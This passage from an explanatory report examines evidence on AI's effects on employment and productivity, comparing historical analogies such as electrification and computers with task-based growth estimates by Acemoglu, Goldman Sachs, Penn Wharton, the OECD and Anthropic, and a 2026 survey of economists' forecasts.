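The Danish evidence weakens the case that AI is the main cause, but it is not conclusive. Denmark has different labor laws and a different technology industry, and the surveys from 2023 and 2024 came before capable AI agents. AI could also reduce graduate hiring at firms that do not use it, if they expect to use it soon or now buy the work from suppliers that do.

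### White-collar employment

A newer estimate covers a much larger group. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US calculated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and the two groups name AI as a possible cause.

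Only the fall of 700,000 was counted. The other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued, and that trend may have been about to slow anyway. White-collar employment also began falling five months before the Census Bureau found only 3.7% of firms using AI, so AI could have prolonged the decline, but something else probably started it.

Most firms report no effect from AI. In the Census Bureau's survey from late 2025 and early 2026, according to Tabarrok, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% said it had made no difference. The answers were nearly the same two years earlier. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

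These answers are weaker evidence if AI affects employment through hiring. A manager who decides not to replace someone who leaves may never think of AI as the reason. But employers also use AI for reasons other than cutting costs. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains at US firms seem to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, both of which can create jobs.

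### Small or late

The national figures may be weak because AI's effect is small: it helps with a limited set of tasks, and companies turn little of the saved time into output. Or the effect may be delayed because companies need years to learn how to use the technology. Most official studies lean toward the second explanation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls the national effect minimal so far, as one would expect while adoption is low, but says it could be quite large within the decade. Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, accepts the Fed paper's finding and still expects AI to raise productivity growth later.

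Economists had a similar argument about computers. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won that year's Nobel Prize for his work on growth, wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers for decades, yet output per hour had grown by only about 1.5% a year since 1973, a puzzle economists called the Solow paradox. Productivity growth then rose to nearly 3% a year between about 1995 and 2004, and much of the improvement came in industries that made computers or used them heavily.

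Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 1994 that part of the explanation was computers' small share of companies' equipment and buildings, even though computers were everywhere. Even very productive machines add little to national output if they are a tiny part of the capital stock. AI is in a similar position because people use it in 6.3% of working hours.

The boom that followed Solow's remark lasted about ten years. It is evidence that a technology can make a country noticeably richer after a long delay, but not that growth would stay high afterwards.

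### Why electric factories took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explains why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and buildings had several floors so that the shafts could be short. The first factory owners to adopt electricity usually replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but did not change how the work was done.

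The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then build cheaper one-story factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Few wanted to tear down a factory that still worked, so most waited until they needed a new one. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. By the 1920s they supplied more than half, and TFP in manufacturing was growing by about 5% a year.

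An office worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a report is using AI much as those first owners used electricity. The startup trial suggests that reorganizing the work matters for AI too. But AI should take less than forty years to spread, because it runs on computers and networks that companies already have. Within four years of ChatGPT's release, about two workers in five were using generative AI every week. Reorganizing a company takes longer than opening an account, but less time than waiting for a factory building to wear out.

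History also gives a biased sample. People write books about electricity and computers because they eventually transformed the economy. A technology with a small effect also has weak productivity figures in its early years, but nobody remembers it as a paradox. These cases show that a long delay is possible. Baily, Byrne and colleagues call integrating revolutionary technologies into the economy "a protracted process", but they are describing technologies already known to be revolutionary.

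### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can lower measured productivity for a while. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Companies that adopt a general-purpose technology have to redesign their procedures, retrain their staff and develop new products. This work is an investment, because companies spend on it now and benefit later. But most of it produces nothing that companies can sell or statisticians can see, so the national accounts leave it out.

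A hypothetical company has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. When it adopts AI, five of them spend a year redesigning its procedures instead of serving customers. The company now sells 95 units with the same labor, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. If the redesign is worth five units, true productivity has not changed. The following year, all 100 workers use the new procedures and produce 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 16%, from 95 to 110, although the company is only 10% more productive than at the start. On a chart, measured productivity roughly follows the shape of a J.

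Statisticians therefore understate productivity growth while companies are building up this invisible capital, and overstate it when the capital starts to raise output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure if one counts the invisible investment that went with computer hardware and software.

The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth, however. A constant amount of invisible investment lowers the measured level of output but not its growth rate. To hide one percentage point of growth every year, the investment has to rise by another 1% of output every year. In a 40-hour week, 1% is 24 minutes per worker. The average American worker could easily be spending that long each week learning to use AI or reorganizing work around it. After five years, though, the figure would have to be two hours a week, on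 top of the time companies already spent on training and reorganization. A large hidden gain should therefore show up in measured growth within several years, or managers should be able to identify the large effort hiding it.

### Data that would tell the readings apart

National productivity growth alone is a poor test of AI's economic impact. Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have a $400 bet, mentioned by Marketplace, on American productivity growth in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if it averages more than 1.8% a year. He could win even if AI contributed almost nothing, because most of the recent pickup in growth came before generative AI had spread.

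The share of working hours that AI saves is more informative. If it keeps rising by a third of a percentage point a year, it will reach about 3.4% at the end of 2029, and the national effect will probably still be hard to see. The late reading requires a much steeper rise. Edelman's finding about near-daily use could be an early sign of one, and would be more convincing if hours at work showed the same increase.

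If workers saved far more time, say 8% of their hours, but productivity growth stayed where it is, delayed adoption could no longer explain the weak figures. Either the saved time would not be turning into output, or statisticians would be missing that output. The second is hard to rule out in services. Soto and colleagues note that output there is often inferred from revenue, so falling prices can distort it, and that AI's contribution may be spread across industries that use it as an input.

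Soto and colleagues recommend watching whether productivity in highly exposed industries pulls further ahead of the rest. The comparison has to account for the lead those industries already had. If AI is causing the gap to widen, it should widen in finance and professional services as well as in the industry that sells AI, and first in the firms that adopted AI early. Firms still on the downward part of a J-curve would show the opposite for a while, so researchers also need data on how much time companies spend on training and reorganization.

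The most important comparison for judging AI's effect on jobs is between firms that use AI and similar firms that do not. If AI is reducing hiring, the decline should grow at firms that use it as agents take on longer tasks, and should spread beyond workers in their early twenties. An equally large decline at the other firms would suggest that the cause is interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom, though some of those firms could also be hiring less in anticipation of AI, which would make the comparison less clear.

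Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The survey came out in February 2026, so both forecasts can be checked in early 2029. If the executives are right, AI will raise productivity at their firms by less than half a percentage point a year, an effect that would be barely detectable in national figures.

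## Estimates of the economic gain over the next ten to twenty years

Economists usually forecast AI's effect on a country's productivity from tasks rather than from executives' forecasts for their own companies, which can't simply be added up because some companies gain at the expense of others. They estimate how much of the economy's work AI will affect and how much cheaper it will make that work, then multiply the two. Their estimates of the productivity gain over the coming decade range from less than 1% in total to more than 1% a year, mostly because they assume different values for those two inputs.

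### Exposed tasks and tasks worth automating

Most estimates begin with exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or substantially speed up. The usual source is a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who took 19,265 tasks from a US government database of what people do in each occupation. They had GPT-4 rate how much of each task a language model could do, including with software that developers might later build around it. They checked its ratings against human ratings of a shorter list of activities.

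An exposed task is worth automating only if AI does it more cheaply than people, counting the cost of installing the system and checking its work. Suppose a large hospital and a village clinic both employ someone to sort incoming letters. The task is equally exposed in both places, but a system that costs $20,000 to set up would pay off only at the hospital, which has far more letters to sort.

Acemoglu estimates that 20% of output is exposed to AI, and he expects roughly 5% of output to be worth automating within ten years. AI Frontiers mistakenly reports that he limits exposure to 5%.

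### Hulten's theorem

The rule behind most of the estimates is a version of Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

If writing letters accounts for 2% of all costs and AI makes it 25% cheaper, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources. Total factor productivity (TFP) therefore rises by about 0.5%, provided the freed workers and equipment are put to other uses.

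The rule explains why AI can transform a task without adding much to the economy. Similarly, halving the price of front-door locks hardly makes houses cheaper, even though every house needs one.

The theorem is exact only for very small savings. Suppose AI cuts the cost of a tenth of all tasks by 90%. The theorem gives a gain of 9%. If people keep using those tasks in the same proportion to everything else, the true gain is 9.9%. If they instead keep spending the same share of their money on those tasks, and so get ten times as much done, the gain is 26%. The theorem works well for savings of the size most trials have found, but it could greatly understate the gain from AI that does whole jobs for almost nothing.

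### Acemoglu's estimate line by line

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the rule to the United States.

| Input or result | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, weighted by wages |
| Exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| All tasks affected | 4.6% | 0.20 × 0.23 |
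| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% | The average of two studies |
| Labor's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | National accounts |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | 0.27 × 0.535 |
| Gain in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 0.046 × 0.144 |

The 23% is the weakest input. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognizes what is in an image, by Maja Svanberg and colleagues. Acemoglu had no other source, so he applied the figure to every kind of AI, which he admitted was "not an innocuous step".

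The 27% is the average of two results. In one trial, ChatGPT helped people finish short writing tasks 40% faster, and in the customer-support study the gain was 14%. Acemoglu left out the first Copilot trial because its exercise was unusually well suited to the model. Including it would raise the labor saving to 36% and the gain in TFP to about 0.9%.

Acemoglu considers even 0.66% an upper bound, because the studies covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, since success is easy to recognize. Diagnosing a persistent cough is harder to learn, because much depends on the patient's circumstances and no one may find out for months whether the diagnosis was right. AI has to learn such tasks mostly by imitating people. Acemoglu assumes that at least 27% of exposed tasks are hard in this way and that AI saves only a quarter as much on them, which lowers the estimate to 0.53%.

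GDP would rise somewhat more than TFP, because companies invest more when they become more productive. Acemoglu puts the gain in GDP at 0.93% to 1.16%, or at most about 1.56% if AI prompts as much investment as earlier automation did. That investment adds to output, but people have to give up some consumption to fund it.

Readers often mistake the main result for a yearly rate. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen stressed that the figure, 0.71% in the version he read, is a total for ten years, or about 0.07% a year. He would have found a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year plausible.

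### Changing one input at a time

The next table keeps Acemoglu's other inputs and changes only the one named.

| Change | Calculation | Gain in TFP over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 0.66% |
| 40% of tasks are exposed | 0.40 × 0.23 × 0.144 | 1.3% |
| AI does the affected tasks without any labor | 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.535 | 2.5% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 0.20 × 0.144 | 2.9% |
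| AI affects 25% of all tasks, as Goldman Sachs assumes | 0.25 × 0.144 | 3.6% |

Raising the share worth automating from 23% to 100% would increase the gain the most, more than quadrupling it. But each of these changes would add less than half a percentage point a year. If AI affected every task in the economy and still saved only 14.4% on each, the gain would be 14.4%, slightly less than the boom Goldman Sachs described in 2023. A gain that large would therefore require AI to affect many more tasks and save far more on each.

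*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses nearly the same formula but estimates a much larger gain, about 20% over the decade. It multiplies 19.9% of tasks by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labor share of 57%. The 175.1% comes from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, extrapolated to better models.

Two choices account for most of the difference. The calculation leaves out the 23%, so it assumes that companies will automate every exposed task. It also treats a rise in output per hour as a cost saving, although no saving can exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour needs 64% less time for each task. Using 64% instead of 175.1% gives a gain of 7.2%, or about 12% if people keep spending the same share of their money on the cheaper work. Restoring the 23% reduces the 7.2% to 1.7%.

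### Goldman Sachs's productivity boom

The best-known optimistic estimate came from Goldman Sachs, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated that AI could automate a quarter of work tasks in the United States. They predicted that it would add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth for ten years, which would leave output per hour about 16% higher than it would otherwise be.

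They calculated the gain from AI's effects on workers, rather than by multiplying the quarter of tasks by a cost saving. They assumed that AI would fully replace 7% of workers, most of whom would find slightly less productive jobs, and raise the productivity of another 63%. They based the size of the second effect on studies of companies that had adopted AI, which typically found that productivity grew 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. Those studies date from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was widely used, and companies that adopted AI early may have been growing faster anyway. The 2 to 3 point figure is probably too high for an average company.

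Hatzius and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.3 to about 3 percentage points a year, depending mainly on the difficulty of the tasks AI can do. Their main scenario assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point difficulty scale, such as working out the interest cost of financing a new building. If AI could also do level 6 tasks, such as analyzing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, the boost would be 2.9 points.

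Hatzius and colleagues expected the boom to begin once about half of businesses had adopted AI, as they thought had happened with electricity and personal computers. If adoption continued at the past year's pace, it would reach that level around the end of 2029, and the ten-year boom would run through the 2030s. If the same gains took twenty years, the annual boost would be half as large.

Goldman Sachs' later forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, keeps the 25% figure but puts the boost to US growth at 0.4 percentage points by 2034. People who quote the earlier 1.5-point figure as a forecast for the 2020s omit its condition that AI must first be in wide use.

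### Penn Wharton's slow rise

Arnon uses Acemoglu's method in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a paper for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He estimates that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 than it would otherwise be, nearly 3% higher by 2055 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

Arnon puts exposure to AI at 40%, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both use ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. One category in those ratings covers tasks of which AI could do 50% to 90%, and Eloundou and colleagues gave it a score of 0.5 for use in calculations. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do 50% of the work in these tasks. He counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left the whole category out. Arnon follows the original definition, so 40% is probably the better figure.

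The exposed work is unevenly spread across occupations. It makes up 75.5% of tasks in office and administrative support, 23.1% among doctors, nurses and other health professionals, and 2.6% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. AI could do only about 1% of jobs entirely.

Arnon keeps the 23%, so AI affects just under 10% of GDP at first. He expects this share to rise to about 15% over two decades, and the saving in labor costs to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. He adds an adoption rate, so the gains arrive gradually. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 points in 2032, then fades as companies run out of tasks to automate. A boost of less than 0.04 points a year remains because the industries that use AI most also grow fastest and come to make up more of the economy.

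### The OECD's range

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a study for the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimate that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth in the United States and Britain. Their estimate for Italy and Japan is lower, at 0.2 to 0.8 points, because finance, software and professional services make up less of those economies and fewer companies there are likely to adopt AI.

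They replace the 23% with the share of companies that will use AI in their core business. In the United States, that share reaches 30% by 2034 if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, and about 60% if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

They also assume a 30% saving and apply it to all costs, not just wages, because a worker who finishes early also frees the desk and computer. This choice alone roughly doubles the result compared with Acemoglu's method. It makes sense for a company that gets more work out of the same office, but a company that cuts staff and keeps paying rent on the empty desks saves only the wages.

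If half of all tasks were exposed to AI and 60% of companies used it for them, a 30% saving would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by 9% over ten years (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3). Filippucci, Gal and Schief reach a similar upper figure in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where a detailed model of 65 US industries gives up to 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year. Their 2024 paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, gave a main range of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year.

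Their model allows for the Baumol effect. When some industries become much more productive, their prices fall, and people may spend a growing share of their income on industries that have not improved, such as haircuts and nursing. This slows the country's average productivity growth. Filippucci and colleagues find that the effect is small if customers readily switch to the cheaper products or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

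### Levels and yearly growth compared

The newest estimates are no closer together. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, from November 2025, used Claude's estimates of the time it saves on each task to calculate a labor productivity gain of 1.8% a year for ten years. Anthropic (2026) then measured how often Claude succeeds at its tasks. Accounting for failures reduced the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, and allowing for bottlenecks reduced it further.

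Economists at the Canadian bank BMO note that Anthropic has an interest in high estimates, and say most private-sector economists expect a gain of only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. The Congressional Budget Office, the US Congress's forecaster, includes 0.1 percentage points from AI in its growth forecast for 2026 to 2036, according to AEI's *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*.

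In the table, "about" marks levels that come from compounding the yearly figure over ten years.

| Estimate | What rises | Added to yearly growth | Level after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | TFP | 0.06 points | 0.66% higher |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2026 | Productivity | 0.1 points | about 1% higher |
| Arnon, 2025 | TFP and GDP | 0.2 points at the peak in 2032 | 1.5% higher by 2035 |
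| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, for the US | Labor productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 points | about 4% to 14% higher |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | TFP | up to 0.9 points | up to about 9% higher |
| Anthropic, January 2026, before bottlenecks | Labor productivity | 1.0 to 1.2 points | about 10% to 13% higher |
| Hatzius and colleagues, 2023 | Labor productivity | 1.5 points once AI is in wide use | about 16% higher |

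Even a fraction of a percentage point matters in economies that grow slowly. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), labor productivity in the G7 countries grew by only 0.6% a year between 2014 and 2023. An extra 1.3% of US GDP would be worth $416 billion after one year.

Estimates attributed to the same organization can differ widely depending on which technologies they cover. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the consulting firm McKinsey's estimate as 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year, while Acemoglu quotes a McKinsey range of 1.5 to 3.4 that includes other automation technologies.

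Some of these estimates also depend on others. Economists at the International Monetary Fund started from Acemoglu's inputs in their study of Europe. A study from the Bank for International Settlements assumed a boost of 1.5 points, citing Goldman Sachs among its sources, so it isn't independent support for the Goldman Sachs estimate. If the exposure ratings or the 23% figure are wrong, several estimates are wrong.

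Cunningham reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula as Acemoglu but read the evidence on each input differently. They got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

The estimates differ even more over twenty years. In Arnon's estimate, the second decade adds less than another 1.5% because adoption slows during the 2030s. If Goldman Sachs is right about both the size and the delay of the gain, most of the 16% would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

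### Estimates built on the models of 2023

The strongest objection to the low estimates is that they are based on old AI models. The writing trial used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and the first version of Copilot ran on a relative of GPT-3. METR puts the time horizon of the 2023 GPT-4 models at under four minutes, compared with 27 hours for the best public models now.

However, Eloundou and colleagues allowed for software that did not exist yet, so their ratings already include part of this progress. More capable AI also won't necessarily be used more. An updated version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) reports that Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that AI agents had arrived faster than he expected when he wrote his estimate, but maintained that companies were still slow to adopt them in production.

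Economists also disagree about hard tasks. Anton Korinek thinks that difficulty is a continuous scale and that AI will keep moving up it, eventually learning the tasks Acemoglu calls hard. AI Frontiers suggests a test based on wages. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up, AI is probably still confined to easy tasks. If wage gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining can explain, AI is probably learning the hard ones too.

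Wages provide slow evidence, and they respond to many things besides AI. Epoch AI's tests on its own work offer quicker evidence because they include tasks requiring judgment, which are close to what Acemoglu means by hard tasks. Fable 5.2's better results in November suggest that AI is getting better at such tasks, though it has yet to complete one to the full standard.

### New products and faster research

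Acemoglu says AI could raise productivity by taking over tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two. Arnon's estimate also leaves out new products and any effect on innovation.

New tasks may matter most in the long run. Acemoglu agrees, and told Fortune (2026) that they are the real way for AI to complement people. His example is podcasts, which greatly expanded demand for news instead of just helping newspapers print faster. He leaves these gains out of his estimate because he sees little sign that AI developers are aiming for them.

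Some new products are also harmful. A study that Acemoglu cites found that people will pay to use Instagram and TikTok while others use them, but would prefer that nobody did. Acemoglu applies this finding to AI in a calculation he calls very speculative. In it, AI appears to raise GDP by 2% while leaving people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of their consumption. Estimates that leave out new products are probably too low for GDP, but they may not understate the benefit to people by as much.

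Faster research could have a larger effect than either. Acemoglu leaves it out because he does not expect large scientific advances from AI to affect the economy within ten years. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect few such advances. The mathematical results of 2026 cast doubt on that, but it is still reasonable to expect little economic effect within that period. A drug that AI designs in 2027 still has to go through clinical trials, win approval and reach patients, which can take most of a decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also describes how research steps that are hard to improve can hold back the rest. The omission is therefore minor in an estimate for 2035 but could be serious in one for 2045.

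### Whether savings in trials carry over

The remaining objection is that the estimates are too high. Researchers tend to test AI on tasks where they expect it to help, and trials rarely include the cost of introducing AI across a company. Acemoglu warns in Fortune that even widespread automation may bring little gain if the improvement is marginal or integration costs reduce it.

On the other hand, trials of old models may understate what new ones save, and the average saving in ordinary use appears to be close to the 27% Acemoglu assumed. In the survey from the second quarter of 2026, workers used generative AI in 6.3% of their hours and said it saved them time equal to 2.2% of their hours. Without AI, the same work would have taken 8.5% of their hours, so they reported saving 26% (2.2 ÷ 8.5). Workers may well exaggerate, but there is no sign in the survey that savings are much smaller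 outside trials.

### The inputs that have moved by 2026

The same survey suggests that AI already affects more work than Acemoglu expected it to within ten years. His inputs imply that AI will save about 1.2% of all labor costs over that period (0.046 × 0.27). Workers reported saving 2.2% of all hours less than four years after ChatGPT came out. Even if the true saving is half that, it nearly matches his ten-year figure. The theorem assumes that companies turn saved time into output, which they may not yet have done.

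Adoption has also been faster than Arnon assumed. He based his timeline on earlier technologies, which 40% to 50% of workers were using after about ten years. By mid-2026, 39.2% of workers were already using generative AI, though most used it for only a small part of the week.

The share of exposed tasks worth automating has probably risen too, because AI has become much cheaper. As a check on his main result, Acemoglu considered a projection in which computing costs fall by 22% a year. Epoch AI estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, or by 92%. But companies also have to pay for installation and checking, which have not become cheaper nearly as fast, so the share has surely risen by much less than the price has fallen.

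AI can also do harder tasks now, closer to those in Goldman Sachs's more powerful scenarios. The best models can probably do much of the hospital cost analysis that Hatzius and colleagues placed at level 6. The average saving per task has changed least of the inputs. Agents could raise it sharply, as in the Bun rewrite, but only where checking their work takes much less time than doing it.

One can rerun Acemoglu's formula with inputs that fit this evidence better. If 40% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating, and AI saves 40% of the labor on them, TFP rises by 4.3% over ten years (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.535), or about 0.4 points a year. The share worth automating is a guess. If it is still 23%, the gain is 2%, and if it reaches 80%, the gain is 6.8%.

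## What economists and forecasters expect by 2030 and 2050

An overall forecast takes every possibility into account, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. A conditional forecast assumes that something in particular happens, for example that AI outperforms most workers by 2030. If p is the probability of such AI, the overall forecast of growth is

p × growth with it + (1 − p) × growth without it.

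Two economists can make the same overall growth forecast but disagree about how likely such AI is and how much it would raise growth. Suppose both expect growth of 2% a year without it. One gives it a 10% chance and expects it to bring 12% growth, while the other gives it a 50% chance and expects 4% growth. Both overall forecasts come to 3%. Only the conditional forecasts, 12% and 4%, show how much the two disagree about AI's effect on the economy.

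The March 2026 working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, collected both kinds of forecast from the same people. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes the paper's estimates as likely to remain the best available for some time.

### Who took part

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments.

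Karger and colleagues found the economists through conference programs, the staff lists of the top 100 economics departments, and publications on AI or economic growth. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply leading models and 25 studied AI policy at American think tanks. The survey took about eight hours, and experts received $100 an hour.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, then estimated the probability that a panel of experts at that time would choose each one as the best match.

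| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes good literature reviews, but breakthroughs come almost entirely from people | Automated labs quickly improve existing technology, such as solar cells | AI does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance programming | AI can do about half of the jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
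| Business | AI handles clearly defined tasks of up to an hour | AI reliably runs projects lasting several days | AI manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives |
| Robots | Robots load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | Robots do so in any American home as fast as most people | Robots do this and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

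An ability counts in the scenarios only if AI is about as reliable at it as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay. The scenarios don't cover how widely people use AI. All four groups considered the rapid scenario the least likely.

### Growth and work in each scenario

The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly US GDP growth. The last column gives the group's typical 80% range. The median respondent saw a 10% chance of growth below this range and 10% above it.

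| Group | Overall, 2025–2029 | Rapid, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid, 2045–2049 | Range for rapid, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

Economists' overall forecast of 2.5% annual growth is close to the 2.4% the US economy averaged from 2021 to 2025. It includes about half a percentage point from better AI, since they expected only 2.0% in the slow scenario. The rapid scenario adds 1.5 points by the late 2040s, the top of Syverson's range for past general-purpose technologies. The median economist therefore expects even AI that surpasses people at most tasks to raise growth roughly as much as electricity did, which supports the strong claim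 but not the transformative one.

In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to spread. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs that outweigh these obstacles.

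In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults were in the labor force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. Economists expected the share to fall to 59.2% by 2050 in the slow scenario, mainly because the population is aging, and to 55.0% in the rapid one. Karger and colleagues calculate that the difference is about ten million jobs.

Economists expected unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so they seem to think most of these people would stop looking for work. With fewer people working, output per hour would grow 4.0% a year, faster than GDP. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939, up from 71.2% in 2023.

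### Why economists disagree about growth

To find out why forecasts differ, Karger and colleagues split the variance in the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread, into its sources. The method is like repeatedly drawing a scenario according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considers plausible in that scenario. The growth rates drawn vary for four reasons.

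| Source of the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario | 75.3% |
| Economists disagree about growth in a given scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 5.0% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI (19.4%) is much larger than disagreement about how soon capable AI will arrive (0.3%), but both are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty.

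The method could have given the opposite result. In a hypothetical example from the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6% to 8% with rapid progress and 2.0% to 2.4% without it. The difference between scenarios accounts for 89% of the variance there. In the real survey, growth differs much less between scenarios. Weighting the economists' median forecasts by the average probability they gave each scenario yields growth of about 2.6% for the late 2040s. Doubling the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 28% would raise this by only 0.15 percentage points.

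Marginal Revolution quotes a summary that attributes 5.2% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure is roughly the sum of the last two rows, and nearly all of it reflects each economist's own uncertainty rather than disagreement between economists.

The method exaggerates the result by treating slow and moderate progress as a single scenario, because respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. If two economists' growth forecasts differ because one expects slow progress and the other moderate progress, the method counts this as disagreement about economics. The combined scenario accounts for 12.4 points of the 19.4%. However, the median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress are only 0.8 points apart, so combining them probably explains little of the total. The 7.0 points from the rapid scenario alone are still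 far more than 0.3%.

### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts, each with its own assumptions about AI, and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his list, a model by Korinek and Suh produces growth of about 18% a year, but it assumes that AI automates all work within 20 years. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points a year assumes that AI affects 4.6% of tasks. Each result could be right under its own assumptions.

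The same list also contains evidence against Cunningham's conclusion. Epoch AI's GATE model can produce world growth of 12% a year when AI has automated only 40% of tasks. The surveyed economists expected 3.5% even if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Slow adoption may explain part of the gap, since the model counts tasks that AI actually does and the survey counts tasks it could do. But how fast companies adopt capable AI is itself an economic question.

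Cunningham has since come closer to this kind of disagreement. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) describes working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can, and answers that things "would go bananas". Few of the surveyed economists expected anything like that from the rapid scenario.

The economists may have pictured weaker AI than the scenario described. Karger and colleagues report that respondents who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. An economist who expects slower progress in robotics will forecast less growth, and the calculation then counts that doubt about AI as a doubt about its economic effects. The rapid scenario also doesn't cover AI that does all work, since people still set the overall direction. The survey therefore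 cannot show whether economists disagree about that case mainly because of their views on AI or their views on economics.

### Weaknesses of the survey

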